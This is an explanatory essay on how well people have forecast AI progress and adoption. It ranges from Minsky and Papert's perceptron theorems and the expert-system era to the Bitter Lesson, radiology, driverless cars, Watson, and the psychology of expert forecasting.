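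*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) reports that perhaps a hundred groups experimented with perceptrons, with "generally disappointing" results. The machines coped with very simple problems but did much worse as the problems got harder, and making them bigger didn't usually help much.

Minsky and Papert wanted to know what such a machine could do with the best possible weights, however it found them. They defined a perceptron as a device that answers "yes" when

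weight₁ × detector₁ + weight₂ × detector₂ + … > threshold

where each detector counts as 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. They then proved that if each detector sees only a small area, no choice of weights lets the machine tell whether a figure is all in one piece.

The proof uses a long figure whose two ends work like the two switches of a staircase light. The figure starts in two pieces. Redrawing either end joins the pieces, but redrawing both ends separates them again. No detector can see both ends at once, so the effects of the two changes simply add up. With illustrative numbers:

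| Figure | Score relative to threshold | Machine's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | Not connected | Not connected |
| Left end redrawn | −1 + 2 = 1 | Connected | Connected |
| Right end redrawn | −1 + 2 = 1 | Connected | Connected |
| Both ends redrawn | −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 | Connected | Not connected |

Any weights that get the first three figures right must get the fourth wrong. Each change alone has to be large enough to cross the threshold, so the two together must also cross it.

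Minsky and Papert extended the theorem to detectors that can look anywhere but only at a limited number of points. On a 100-by-100 grid, a perceptron would need detectors that each examined many hundreds of points. By contrast, detectors that each look at only three points can tell whether a figure is convex.

These results concern machines with no feedback loops and a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert wrote that there was "little to say about all perceptrons in general". A network with a second layer can solve the staircase problem. For example, one unit can respond to a change on the left, another to a change on the right, and a third can output "yes" when exactly one of them fires. But in 1969 nobody knew an efficient way to train such a network. According to *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, people concluded from this that no training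 method existed, and from the theorems that neural networks were useless for vision.

Minsky and Papert's doubts went beyond their theorems. They saw little chance that much good would come from a general-purpose perceptron whose detectors had not been chosen with a task in mind. They were less dogmatic about the field as a whole. Looking back on the early enthusiasm for thinking machines, they wrote that "only the future could tell which directions were to be the best". They also thought the solemn experts who complained about exaggerated claims had, on balance, been more wrong than the enthusiasts.

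### Low standing and recovery

According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the book soon reduced funding for neural networks to almost nothing. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Olazaran describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. He argues that people can always interpret scientific evidence in more than one way, and that a debate ends when one side has gathered more allies and resources. In a later paper, he attributes the official verdict, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, to the growing power of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules and symbols.

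That plausibly explains how a result about one family of machines became a verdict on all neural networks, but it goes too far as an account of the theorems, which would be true whoever had the money. Papert later described the episode as a fight over money. Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* reproduces his fable of two sisters, one natural and one artificial, who compete for the research funds of "Lord DARPA", the US defence research agency. Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen whom the artificial sister's side sends to kill the natural one.

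In the 1980s researchers began to train multi-layer networks by back-propagation. The method compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The network can then learn its own detectors, instead of having them wired at random as Rosenblatt's were.

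Someone posting as Minsky on a forum pointed out that back-propagation refuted none of the theorems in *Perceptrons*, because they concern whether suitable weights exist. The commenter added that back-propagation can get stuck at a solution that is better only than those close to it. This problem has mattered much less in very large networks than critics expected.

Even after back-propagation, neural networks were out of favour for much of the next 25 years, until AlexNet's success in 2012. Hardware is part of the reason. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the perceptron controversy* argues that early computers worked by reusing a small amount of expensive silicon, whereas a neural network needs many connections working in parallel. On this view, neural networks would have been unaffordable twenty years earlier even if someone had known how to train them.

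Rosenblatt's critics were right about the machine he had, but he turned out to be right about neural networks more broadly and about many of their uses, since they now read handwriting, recognise speech and translate. A forecaster in 1970 who had checked every proof and experiment would still have had no good way of knowing that neural networks would later succeed.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

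While neural networks had little funding, companies were willing to pay for symbolic AI. The first commercially successful expert system, R1, helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook quoted by Muehlhauser. By 1988 the company was using 40 expert systems. The chemicals company DuPont was using 100 and developing 500 more, and nearly every major American corporation was using or investigating the technology.

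The savings varied widely. DuPont's systems together saved about $10 million a year, or $100,000 each if all the savings came from the 100 in use. R1 alone saved 400 times as much as the average DuPont system. Anyone who judged the approach by R1, its most famous product, would have expected far too much from the next system.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its planners chose logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. They also wanted special machines that could make many inferences at once. The United States responded with a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation.

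The Japanese project had spent roughly $400 million when it ended in 1992 after ten years. Its engineers built working parallel computers and wrote software for them, but the machines could not hold a conversation or translate freely. By then, ordinary computers were so fast and cheap that there was little demand for specialised ones. The American market for specialised AI computers had already collapsed in the late 1980s. Many companies also found large sets of rules expensive to maintain, because engineers had to revise them whenever products or procedures changed.

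In 1985, a forecaster who compared rule-based programs with neural networks by their products, customers and government support would have chosen the rule-based approach, which would have been the wrong choice for general AI. The rule-based program R1 did save money, and such programs survived inside ordinary business software, but these successes were poor evidence of which approach would do better in the long run.

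### The Bitter Lesson as a rule for choosing

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a rule that would have given the right answer. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computing power, namely search and learning, had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

His explanation depends on the length of a research project. Computing power gets steadily cheaper, but the amount available hardly changes during any one project, so the easiest way to improve a system is to add what people know about the task. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes one that relies on human knowledge.

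Suppose a knowledge-based program scores 50 and gains 1 point each time computing power doubles, while a general method scores 30 and gains 3. If computing power doubles every two years, the knowledge-based program is still 17 points ahead at the end of a three-year project. The general method catches up after 20 years. Anyone who compared the two before then would have correctly reported that the knowledge-based program was better.

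In *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as the cases Sutton relied on. He adds that researchers find Sutton's lesson unappealing because they enjoy getting results from their own understanding of a problem. Go is the clearest case because AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. Chess is more doubtful, if Simon and Munakata were right about how much Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge.

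The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two studies that support the rule. One covers twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference and finds strong agreement with it. The other finds that, in one kind of reinforcement learning, general techniques for keeping training stable did significantly better than techniques designed for reinforcement learning itself. Both studies look back at areas where learning had already done well, so neither is a strong test of whether the rule can predict which approach will succeed.

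The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the successful systems still contain a great deal of human design. Networks like AlexNet, for example, apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture, so that a cat counts as a cat wherever it appears. People build this into the networks, which don't learn it from data. On this view, researchers have moved their ingenuity from the details of the task to the structure of the learner.

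The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's bitter lesson keeps being right, but asks which problems it applies to. It may hold only for problems that resemble search and learning closely enough, and nobody has defined where that group ends. He suggests that people may learn a different bitter lesson from problems outside it.

The rule is also better at excluding approaches than at choosing one. Rosenblatt's perceptron was a general learning method, but it failed for decades. The Fifth Generation's planners could have said that logical inference was general too, and that their parallel machines were designed to use more computing power. Sutton gave no date by which a general method should overtake its rivals, so a supporter can always answer a failure by asking for more time.

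People disagree about what the rule implies for language models. Many cite it in the models' favour because they improve with more computing power. Sutton himself questioned this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, because language models take in so much human knowledge through their training text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

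### Predicting which research idea will score better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested expert judgement on much smaller choices. They gave people and language models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers, and at least one idea in each test pair was newer than the model's training data.

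Twenty-five specialists in language processing took part in the human test, five for each of five topics. They had written an average of about 19 papers, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each answer. The competing system searched the earlier literature and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had been trained on the outcomes of 6,000 past pairs.

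| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system, all fields | 1,585 | 77% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The specialists scored 48.9%, no better than chance. With only 45 pairs, however, someone with a true accuracy of 60% would fairly often score that low, so the test does not prove that the specialists had no skill. The system got seven more pairs right than their majority vote, which suggests but does not prove that it is better. The 60% score for the best specialist on each topic is probably too high, because Wen and colleagues picked those specialists after seeing the scores.

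The result on 1,585 pairs is much firmer, with a margin of error of about two points. It shows that past papers contain usable information about which methods will work. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, and other leading models did little better. These scores may understate the models' ability, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under that rule, a model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%.

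Wen and colleagues tested whether the system was using a shortcut, such as always preferring the newer idea. Its accuracy was similar whether the newer idea in a pair had won or lost. They also attached the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas, but this did not make the system favor them. Mathematical complexity often misled people. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with much smaller models, using results from public benchmark leaderboards.

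### Two committees and the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger one from 2021, which the committees did not know about, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

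| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | About 50% | 50.6% |

The last row of the table looks worse than the second because most papers were rejected, and the committees agreed about many of those. They found it harder to agree on which papers were good.

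The two committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one chose 29 of the papers they both reviewed for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. In the 54 cases where one committee singled out a paper, the other rejected it 26 times, or 48%, which is about the same as the rate for all accepted papers. Knowing that one committee had singled out a paper, rather than just accepted it, therefore barely helped predict whether the other would accept it.

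Researchers were no better at judging their own papers. They typically gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% were accepted. When two co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about a third of the time.

Agreement between committees would not prove that they were right, so Cortes and Lawrence also looked at how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years later. They compared citations, on a logarithmic scale, with the reviewers' scores:

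| Papers | Reviewers' score | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Likely impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Reviewer's confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

The quality score did not predict which accepted papers would become influential. Reviewers did slightly better when asked about impact, but their answers explained under 3% of the variation. Their confidence was the best predictor, perhaps because clear papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to build on.

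The correlation is weak partly because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation look weaker. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value. But payoffs are very uneven, and a review process that was reasonably good at removing weak papers also rejected one that went on to collect more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

### How far these tests bear on whole approaches

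To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues only paired ideas from the same paper, so the two ideas usually shared a goal, a period and much of their technology. Choosing between them is much more like choosing between two neural network designs from the same year than between neural networks and rule-based systems in 1970. The outcome was also a benchmark score that someone had already measured, so no idea had to wait decades for better hardware.

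In the tests, specialists could barely predict which of two similar methods would score higher now, so their predictions about very different methods several decades ahead probably deserve less trust. This doesn't strictly follow, because large differences can be easier to see than small ones. In 1970, for example, most researchers could have said that hand-written rules would be hard to extend. A computer can learn from 6,000 past pairs, but the history of AI offers only a handful of contests between whole approaches, too few for anyone to learn from in that way.

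### The dispute over language models

The largest current bet is that language models, with further training and more computing power, will lead to human-level AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He left Meta in late 2025 to pursue a different approach, in which systems learn from video and other sensory data to predict how the world will change, and use those predictions to plan.

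LeCun kept working on neural networks while they were out of favour, and he turned out to be right. But some of his claims about language models have been wrong. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could correctly say what happens to the object.

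He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes, as they do on any long task. With an independent 1% chance of error at each step, an answer of 500 steps would be right only 0.7% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but a model can notice and fix mistakes. If it fixes 95% of them, the effective error rate falls to 0.05% and the chance of success rises to 78%. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests that models have become much better at avoiding or correcting errors, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

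Gary Marcus makes a longer list of objections. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, published a passage from an essay he had drafted in the summer of 2025. Most of it describes what language models could not do at the time. It can be compared with what has happened since:

| Marcus's claim in summer 2025 | Later evidence | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Models struggle with unfamiliar circumstances | Best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months | Weaker, at least for puzzles |
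| No sign that models can outcompete scientists except in menial work | Near-perfect FrontierMath scores; many new proofs, some still unchecked | Probably false for mathematics |
| Hardly any domain where models act without human intervention | OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help | Partly overtaken |
| Models can assist scientists but are not scientists | METR's staff found none of the models' proposed AI tests useful | Holds for open-ended research |
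| Not all of these problems will be solved in 24 to 36 months | Due between summer 2027 and summer 2028 | Open |

Dreyfus's record was similar. He was often right about the programs of his day but wrong about how long their weaknesses would last. Marcus's claim with a deadline is more cautious than the rest of his list. He denied that *all* the problems would be solved and in production within three years, so he would be right if even one of them was not.

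Gary Marcus says there are principled reasons for some of neural networks' failures, and traces them to his 1998 analysis of networks with several layers. He argues that such networks do well on cases like those in their training data and badly on others. Minsky and Papert's theorem covers every possible setting of the weights, but Marcus's argument is not a proof of that kind. It is also hard to test from outside a company, because more training data can make unfamiliar cases familiar.

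For a fair test, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model; otherwise, neither would have to concede. The systems behind the recent results learn by reinforcement as well as from text, and they can run programs and use software that checks proofs. Marcus has long favoured combining neural networks with symbolic methods, so he could count a model that relies on a proof checker as support for his view. Supporters of language models could also claim that system, since the model does most of the problem-solving.

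Results from the rival approach would be more informative. Suppose LeCun's kind of system learned to do housework in unfamiliar homes from a few hundred hours of video, while language models with far more data and computing power still failed. That result would be likely only if he is right. If language models succeeded first, with no important new method, that would be strong evidence against his claim. Continued failure by both would provide little evidence about which approach is better, because both might need the same missing idea or better robots.

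## Whether a demonstrated ability foretells its use

Forecasters can be right that AI will gain an ability and still be wrong about when people will use it. The writer Richard Hanania thinks those who expected AI to improve very fast have clearly been right, so he finds it more puzzling that growth, jobs and daily life have changed so little.

A system may do well on a test years before it can do the job, for several reasons:

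- real work includes rare and unclear cases that test designers leave out;
- a job can take many steps in a row, so small error rates add up;
- someone has to pay when the system causes harm;
- regulators may require a person to approve the result;
- installing the system and checking its work can cost more than it saves;
- the job includes tasks that the test never covered.

Even an accurate system can raise mostly false alarms when the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100, and a program detects 95% of the people who have it and clears 95% of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, the program detects 95 of the 100 who are ill but also flags 495 who are healthy, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

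### How errors add up over many steps

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting 100 independent steps right (0.99¹⁰⁰), by the same arithmetic as in LeCun's argument about language models. To complete 99% of these 100-step jobs, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time, and so make one hundredth as many mistakes.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally hard and that a single error ruins the job. The answer changes a great deal when these assumptions are wrong:

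| Situation | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, none corrected | 37% |
| All the errors fall in one job out of ten | 90% |
| One unfamiliar step succeeds only half the time | 18% |
| Someone can check the result, and the system gets three tries | 75% |

The system in the second row also gets 99% of steps right on average, but it makes no mistakes in nine jobs out of ten and fails 10% of the steps in the remaining one. A forecaster who knows only the average can't tell this system from the one in the first row.

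The last row applies only if failures do little harm and are easy to see. A programmer can run the code again after a failed attempt, but a driver can't undo a crash. This is one reason the same reliability may be enough for software long before it is enough for hospitals or roads.

### Hinton's statement about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years. In *AI versus MD*, Mukherjee (2017) quotes him making the same prediction and adding, "It might be ten years."

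Hinton had good evidence about images. Neural networks had improved quickly at recognising photographs, and hospitals already stored most scans digitally. A year later, researchers released CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He says that predicting AI would do the diagnosis was within Hinton's expertise, but that Hinton's advice to stop training people depended on many things outside it.

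The prediction about diagnosis has been fairly accurate. In September 2026, *Science* published results for RADAR, a model that looks for 146 kinds of finding in abdominal scans. il Fatto Nisseno's *Salute* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.913. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen scan with the finding higher than a randomly chosen scan without it, so guessing would score 0.5. At eight outside centres, RADAR still scored 0.895. Older models often did much worse at new hospitals, with accuracy falling by as much as 20 percentage points.

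Models have more trouble with difficult cases where nobody tells them what to look for. In September 2025, researchers at Ashoka University in India tested general AI models on a set of these cases, called Radiology's Last Exam. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51%.

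A second version of the exam, in 2026, gave full points for a confident correct diagnosis, deducted the same number for a confident wrong one, and gave zero for "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. The best models had nearly caught up with the radiologists on accuracy. Much of the remaining gap in scores came from models answering confidently when they should have left the case to a doctor.

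However, hospitals did not need fewer radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and grades Hinton's forecast as a miss for this reason. The grade is fair for his advice about training, but the number of radiologists doesn't show whether neural networks read scans better than they do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025 and that Hinton now says he was speaking only about image analysis.

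### Why hospitals kept their radiologists

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are for radiology. Nearly all of them assist a doctor. To get an assistive tool approved, a developer must show that it matches tools already on sale. A tool that works alone must also recognise and refuse any scan it can't handle.

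Insurance and payment rules also discourage hospitals from letting software work without a doctor. One faulty program could harm thousands of patients, so many malpractice policies cover a diagnosis only if a doctor has reviewed it. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a doctor makes the final reading.

Widespread use doesn't prove that a tool works, either. By 2010, radiologists were using an early form of computer-aided detection on about 74% of American mammograms, and Medicare paid them $7 extra each time. In a study Mousa describes of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In another trial, specialists found 68% of cancers without the software and barely half with it, apparently because many took the absence of a warning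 to mean the image was clear. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

Radiologists also do more than read scans, though estimates of how much more vary. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, interpreting images took 36% of their time. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two studies and got 67% for performing and interpreting scans together. If AI took over all the work in that share and the rest stayed the same, the number of patients per radiologist would rise by this factor:

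1 / (1 − share of time AI takes over)

This gives 1.6 times as many patients with the lower estimate and three times as many with the higher one. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images, and the factor would be even higher for them.

Langlotz expects AI to cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the reduction would come from AI drafting reports and clearing normal X-rays and mammograms without a doctor. He had to rely on his own judgement for many of the inputs.

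He also thinks job losses are unlikely, because he expects growth in the number of scans to more than cancel the saving. His central estimate does not quite support this. The number of scans would have to grow by 49% in five years to cancel a 33% saving. Langlotz says the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, but even doubling in ten years means growth of only 41% in five, so the hours needed would fall by about 5%. His conclusion is more likely to hold if hospitals adopt the tools slowly, as he thinks they will.

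The capability Hinton predicted arrived roughly on time for single findings but later than he expected for difficult cases. His forecast of how it would be used was completely wrong.

### Driverless cars after the 2005 race

In October 2005 a Stanford University team won the Grand Challenge, the defence agency DARPA's race for driverless vehicles. Their car, Stanley, drove 132 miles through the Mojave Desert in just under seven hours, and four other vehicles also finished. No vehicle had got further than eight miles in the first race, a year earlier.

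The desert course had no pedestrians, traffic lights or oncoming traffic, and at 132 miles it was far too short to show that a car was safe. A car that failed once every 44 miles on average would still have a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident every 80 million miles, so a car would have to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal accident before we could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe.

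Carmakers gave dates anyway. In 2013 Nissan promised several affordable self-driving models by 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk said there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. By then the evidence was much better than a desert race. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person ready to take over. That was still a small fraction of 240 million miles.

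Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. In early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

Robotaxi services have expanded slowly, partly because adding each new area costs money. Waymo maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there, and its remote staff advise cars that get stuck. Rare events have also slowed expansion. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a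 year later.

The carmakers missed their dates, but by 2020 cars could drive without a human driver in one carefully mapped area. Anyone who dismissed driverless cars when the deadline passed would also have been wrong. Musk's forecast was also wrong about capability, since Tesla had no car in 2020 that could drive passengers safely without supervision.

### Watson from *Jeopardy!* to medicine

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful players of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. The program searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one against the evidence it found, and buzzed in only when its confidence was high enough. The day after the final episode, IBM and the speech software company Nuance announced that they would adapt Watson for medicine. They expected the first products in 18 to 24 months.

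IBM met that date. In February 2013 it announced a product for a health insurer and another for cancer doctors, which it had developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Hospitals in several countries later bought the cancer product, Watson for Oncology.

IBM's Watson for Oncology wasn't good enough at recommending cancer treatments. A quiz question has one short answer that the organisers already know, whereas a patient's records may be incomplete or contradictory, and specialists often disagree about the best treatment. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained the system partly on invented patients, so it learned their preferences more than which treatments worked. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that IBM's internal documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

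Another cancer centre, MD Anderson in Houston, spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it without using the system to treat patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business, and it now uses the name watsonx for business AI products.

Watson is a clear example of the first-step fallacy. IBM launched it on time, but the capability failed and hospitals gave up the product. The broader idea of a machine that helps with diagnosis survived. The Decoder reports that two newer AI systems, MIRA and AMIE, kept pace with general practitioners in simulated consultations. But these are also tests, and simulated patients leave out some of the difficulties that Watson met in hospitals.

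### How many firms use AI, and what they produce

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share keeps rising at that rate, it will reach half of all firms in early 2031, or in late 2029 if it follows the S-shaped curve that is more usual for the spread of a technology. Two measurements are too few to show which path is more likely. A firm can also answer yes even if only a few of its employees use AI.

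Forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%.

The effect on what firms produce is harder to find. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

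A simple model shows how both figures can be true. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The rest, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval, takes as long as before:

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.3

If writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, a 180% increase in code output raises releases by 30%. Even if writing code took no time, releases could rise by only 56% unless other steps also sped up. But 36% is only the value that fits the two results, and 180% was the largest increase in the study. Some of the extra code may also have been less useful, which would limit the rise in releases even without delays elsewhere.

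### Slow diffusion or fast adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think gaps like these will last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, people adopting the products, and organisations changing how they work. Faster invention does little to speed up the last stage, because institutions, laws and habits change slowly. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors.

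Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions only repeated what the doctor suspected.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a reason to expect faster change. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, including AI companies' revenue. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

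Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the comparison with computers because a family had to spend a lot of money to adopt a computer, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. A 2024 survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The growth in revenue is harder to dismiss because customers are paying, though it doesn't show how much they gain.

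The two sides are closer on dates than their arguments suggest. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of office and other knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It also gives a 50% chance that the gap will be ten years or more, mostly because of regulation.

They disagree more about whether capable AI could speed up its own adoption. A firm that adopts computers has to hire specialists to install and protect them and to train its staff. Astral Codex Ten expects advanced AI to do that work itself. This would remove much of the cost of adoption, but a hospital would still need an insurer and a regulator to accept the result.

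Radiology offers some evidence for both views. Mosaic Clinical Technologies reported in a November 2026 announcement, *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, that the number of radiologists using its AI-assisted reporting software at one large American group had grown from about 40 in spring 2025 to more than 2,200. The software handles 75% of the group's daily reports. This adoption was very fast for medicine, but a radiologist still signs every report, so the group could adopt the software without changing who is responsible.

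Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that replacing them would move the risk to patients. Gans thinks the survival of radiologists should reassure people in other jobs, because radiology seemed especially easy to automate. But payment rules and insurance contracts have protected radiologists, and programmers don't have those protections.

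## Why expert dates go wrong and what makes them better

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades when he made his forecast about radiologists. That work taught him much about what networks could learn but gave him little practice in predicting how long hospitals take to change. Psychologists have studied the conditions under which experience makes people good judges, and forecasting AI timelines meets few of them.

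### Too little feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that experts develop reliable intuitions only if their field has regular patterns and they get long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound. They reached this agreement even though Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often right, while Kahneman had studied confident people who were often wrong.

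James Shanteau, another psychologist, compared professions in *Competence in Experts* (1992). Livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters did well, but stockbrokers, psychiatrists and parole officers did badly. Astronomers study a stable, predictable subject and can check their results, while parole officers have to predict what people will do and may never learn how those kept in prison would have behaved.

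A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can check about 3,650 forecasts in ten years, while a researcher who predicts a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 25 years ahead may be able to check only one in a whole career. AI Impacts thought AI shared several features with fields where experts predict badly, though it had not studied that evidence in depth.

Missing feedback explains why forecasters make large errors and stay overconfident. It doesn't explain the direction of the errors, since a forecaster who never sees results could just as easily be too early as too late.

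### Estimates of one's own work

The planning fallacy makes estimated dates too early. People tend to estimate how long a project will take by imagining the steps going to plan, and ignore how long similar projects have taken. Kahneman often described being on a team that guessed it would need between eighteen months and two and a half years to write a school course on decision-making. It took eight years. One member knew of similar teams, of which about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years.

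Roger Buehler and two colleagues tested this in 1994 on students writing a thesis. On average the students expected to finish in 34 days and took 56. Even their estimates for if everything went as badly as it could averaged only 49 days.

This fits the forecasts that were too early when forecasters were describing their own projects, as Dostert was with his translation system and the carmakers were with their products. It can't explain forecasts that were too late. Buehler's team found that people estimating someone else's work were not optimistic in the same way and tended to allow too much time. A researcher who gives a date for the whole field is mostly estimating other people's work, so this tendency might contribute to the late errors, but that is a guess.

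### Who enters the field and whose dates people hear

A group's dates can also be early because of who is in it. Suppose that 200 people in every 1,000 expect human-level AI within twenty years, and that these people are four times as likely as the rest to become AI researchers:

| | Expect it within 20 years | Expect it later | Share expecting it within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 20% |
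| Those who become researchers | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Quotations, if journalists quote the first group three times as often | 240 | 80 | 75% |

The share rises from 20% to 75% even though nobody has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe. Financial incentives may add to this, because a company leader seeking investors has a reason to give an early date and a journalist has a reason to print it.

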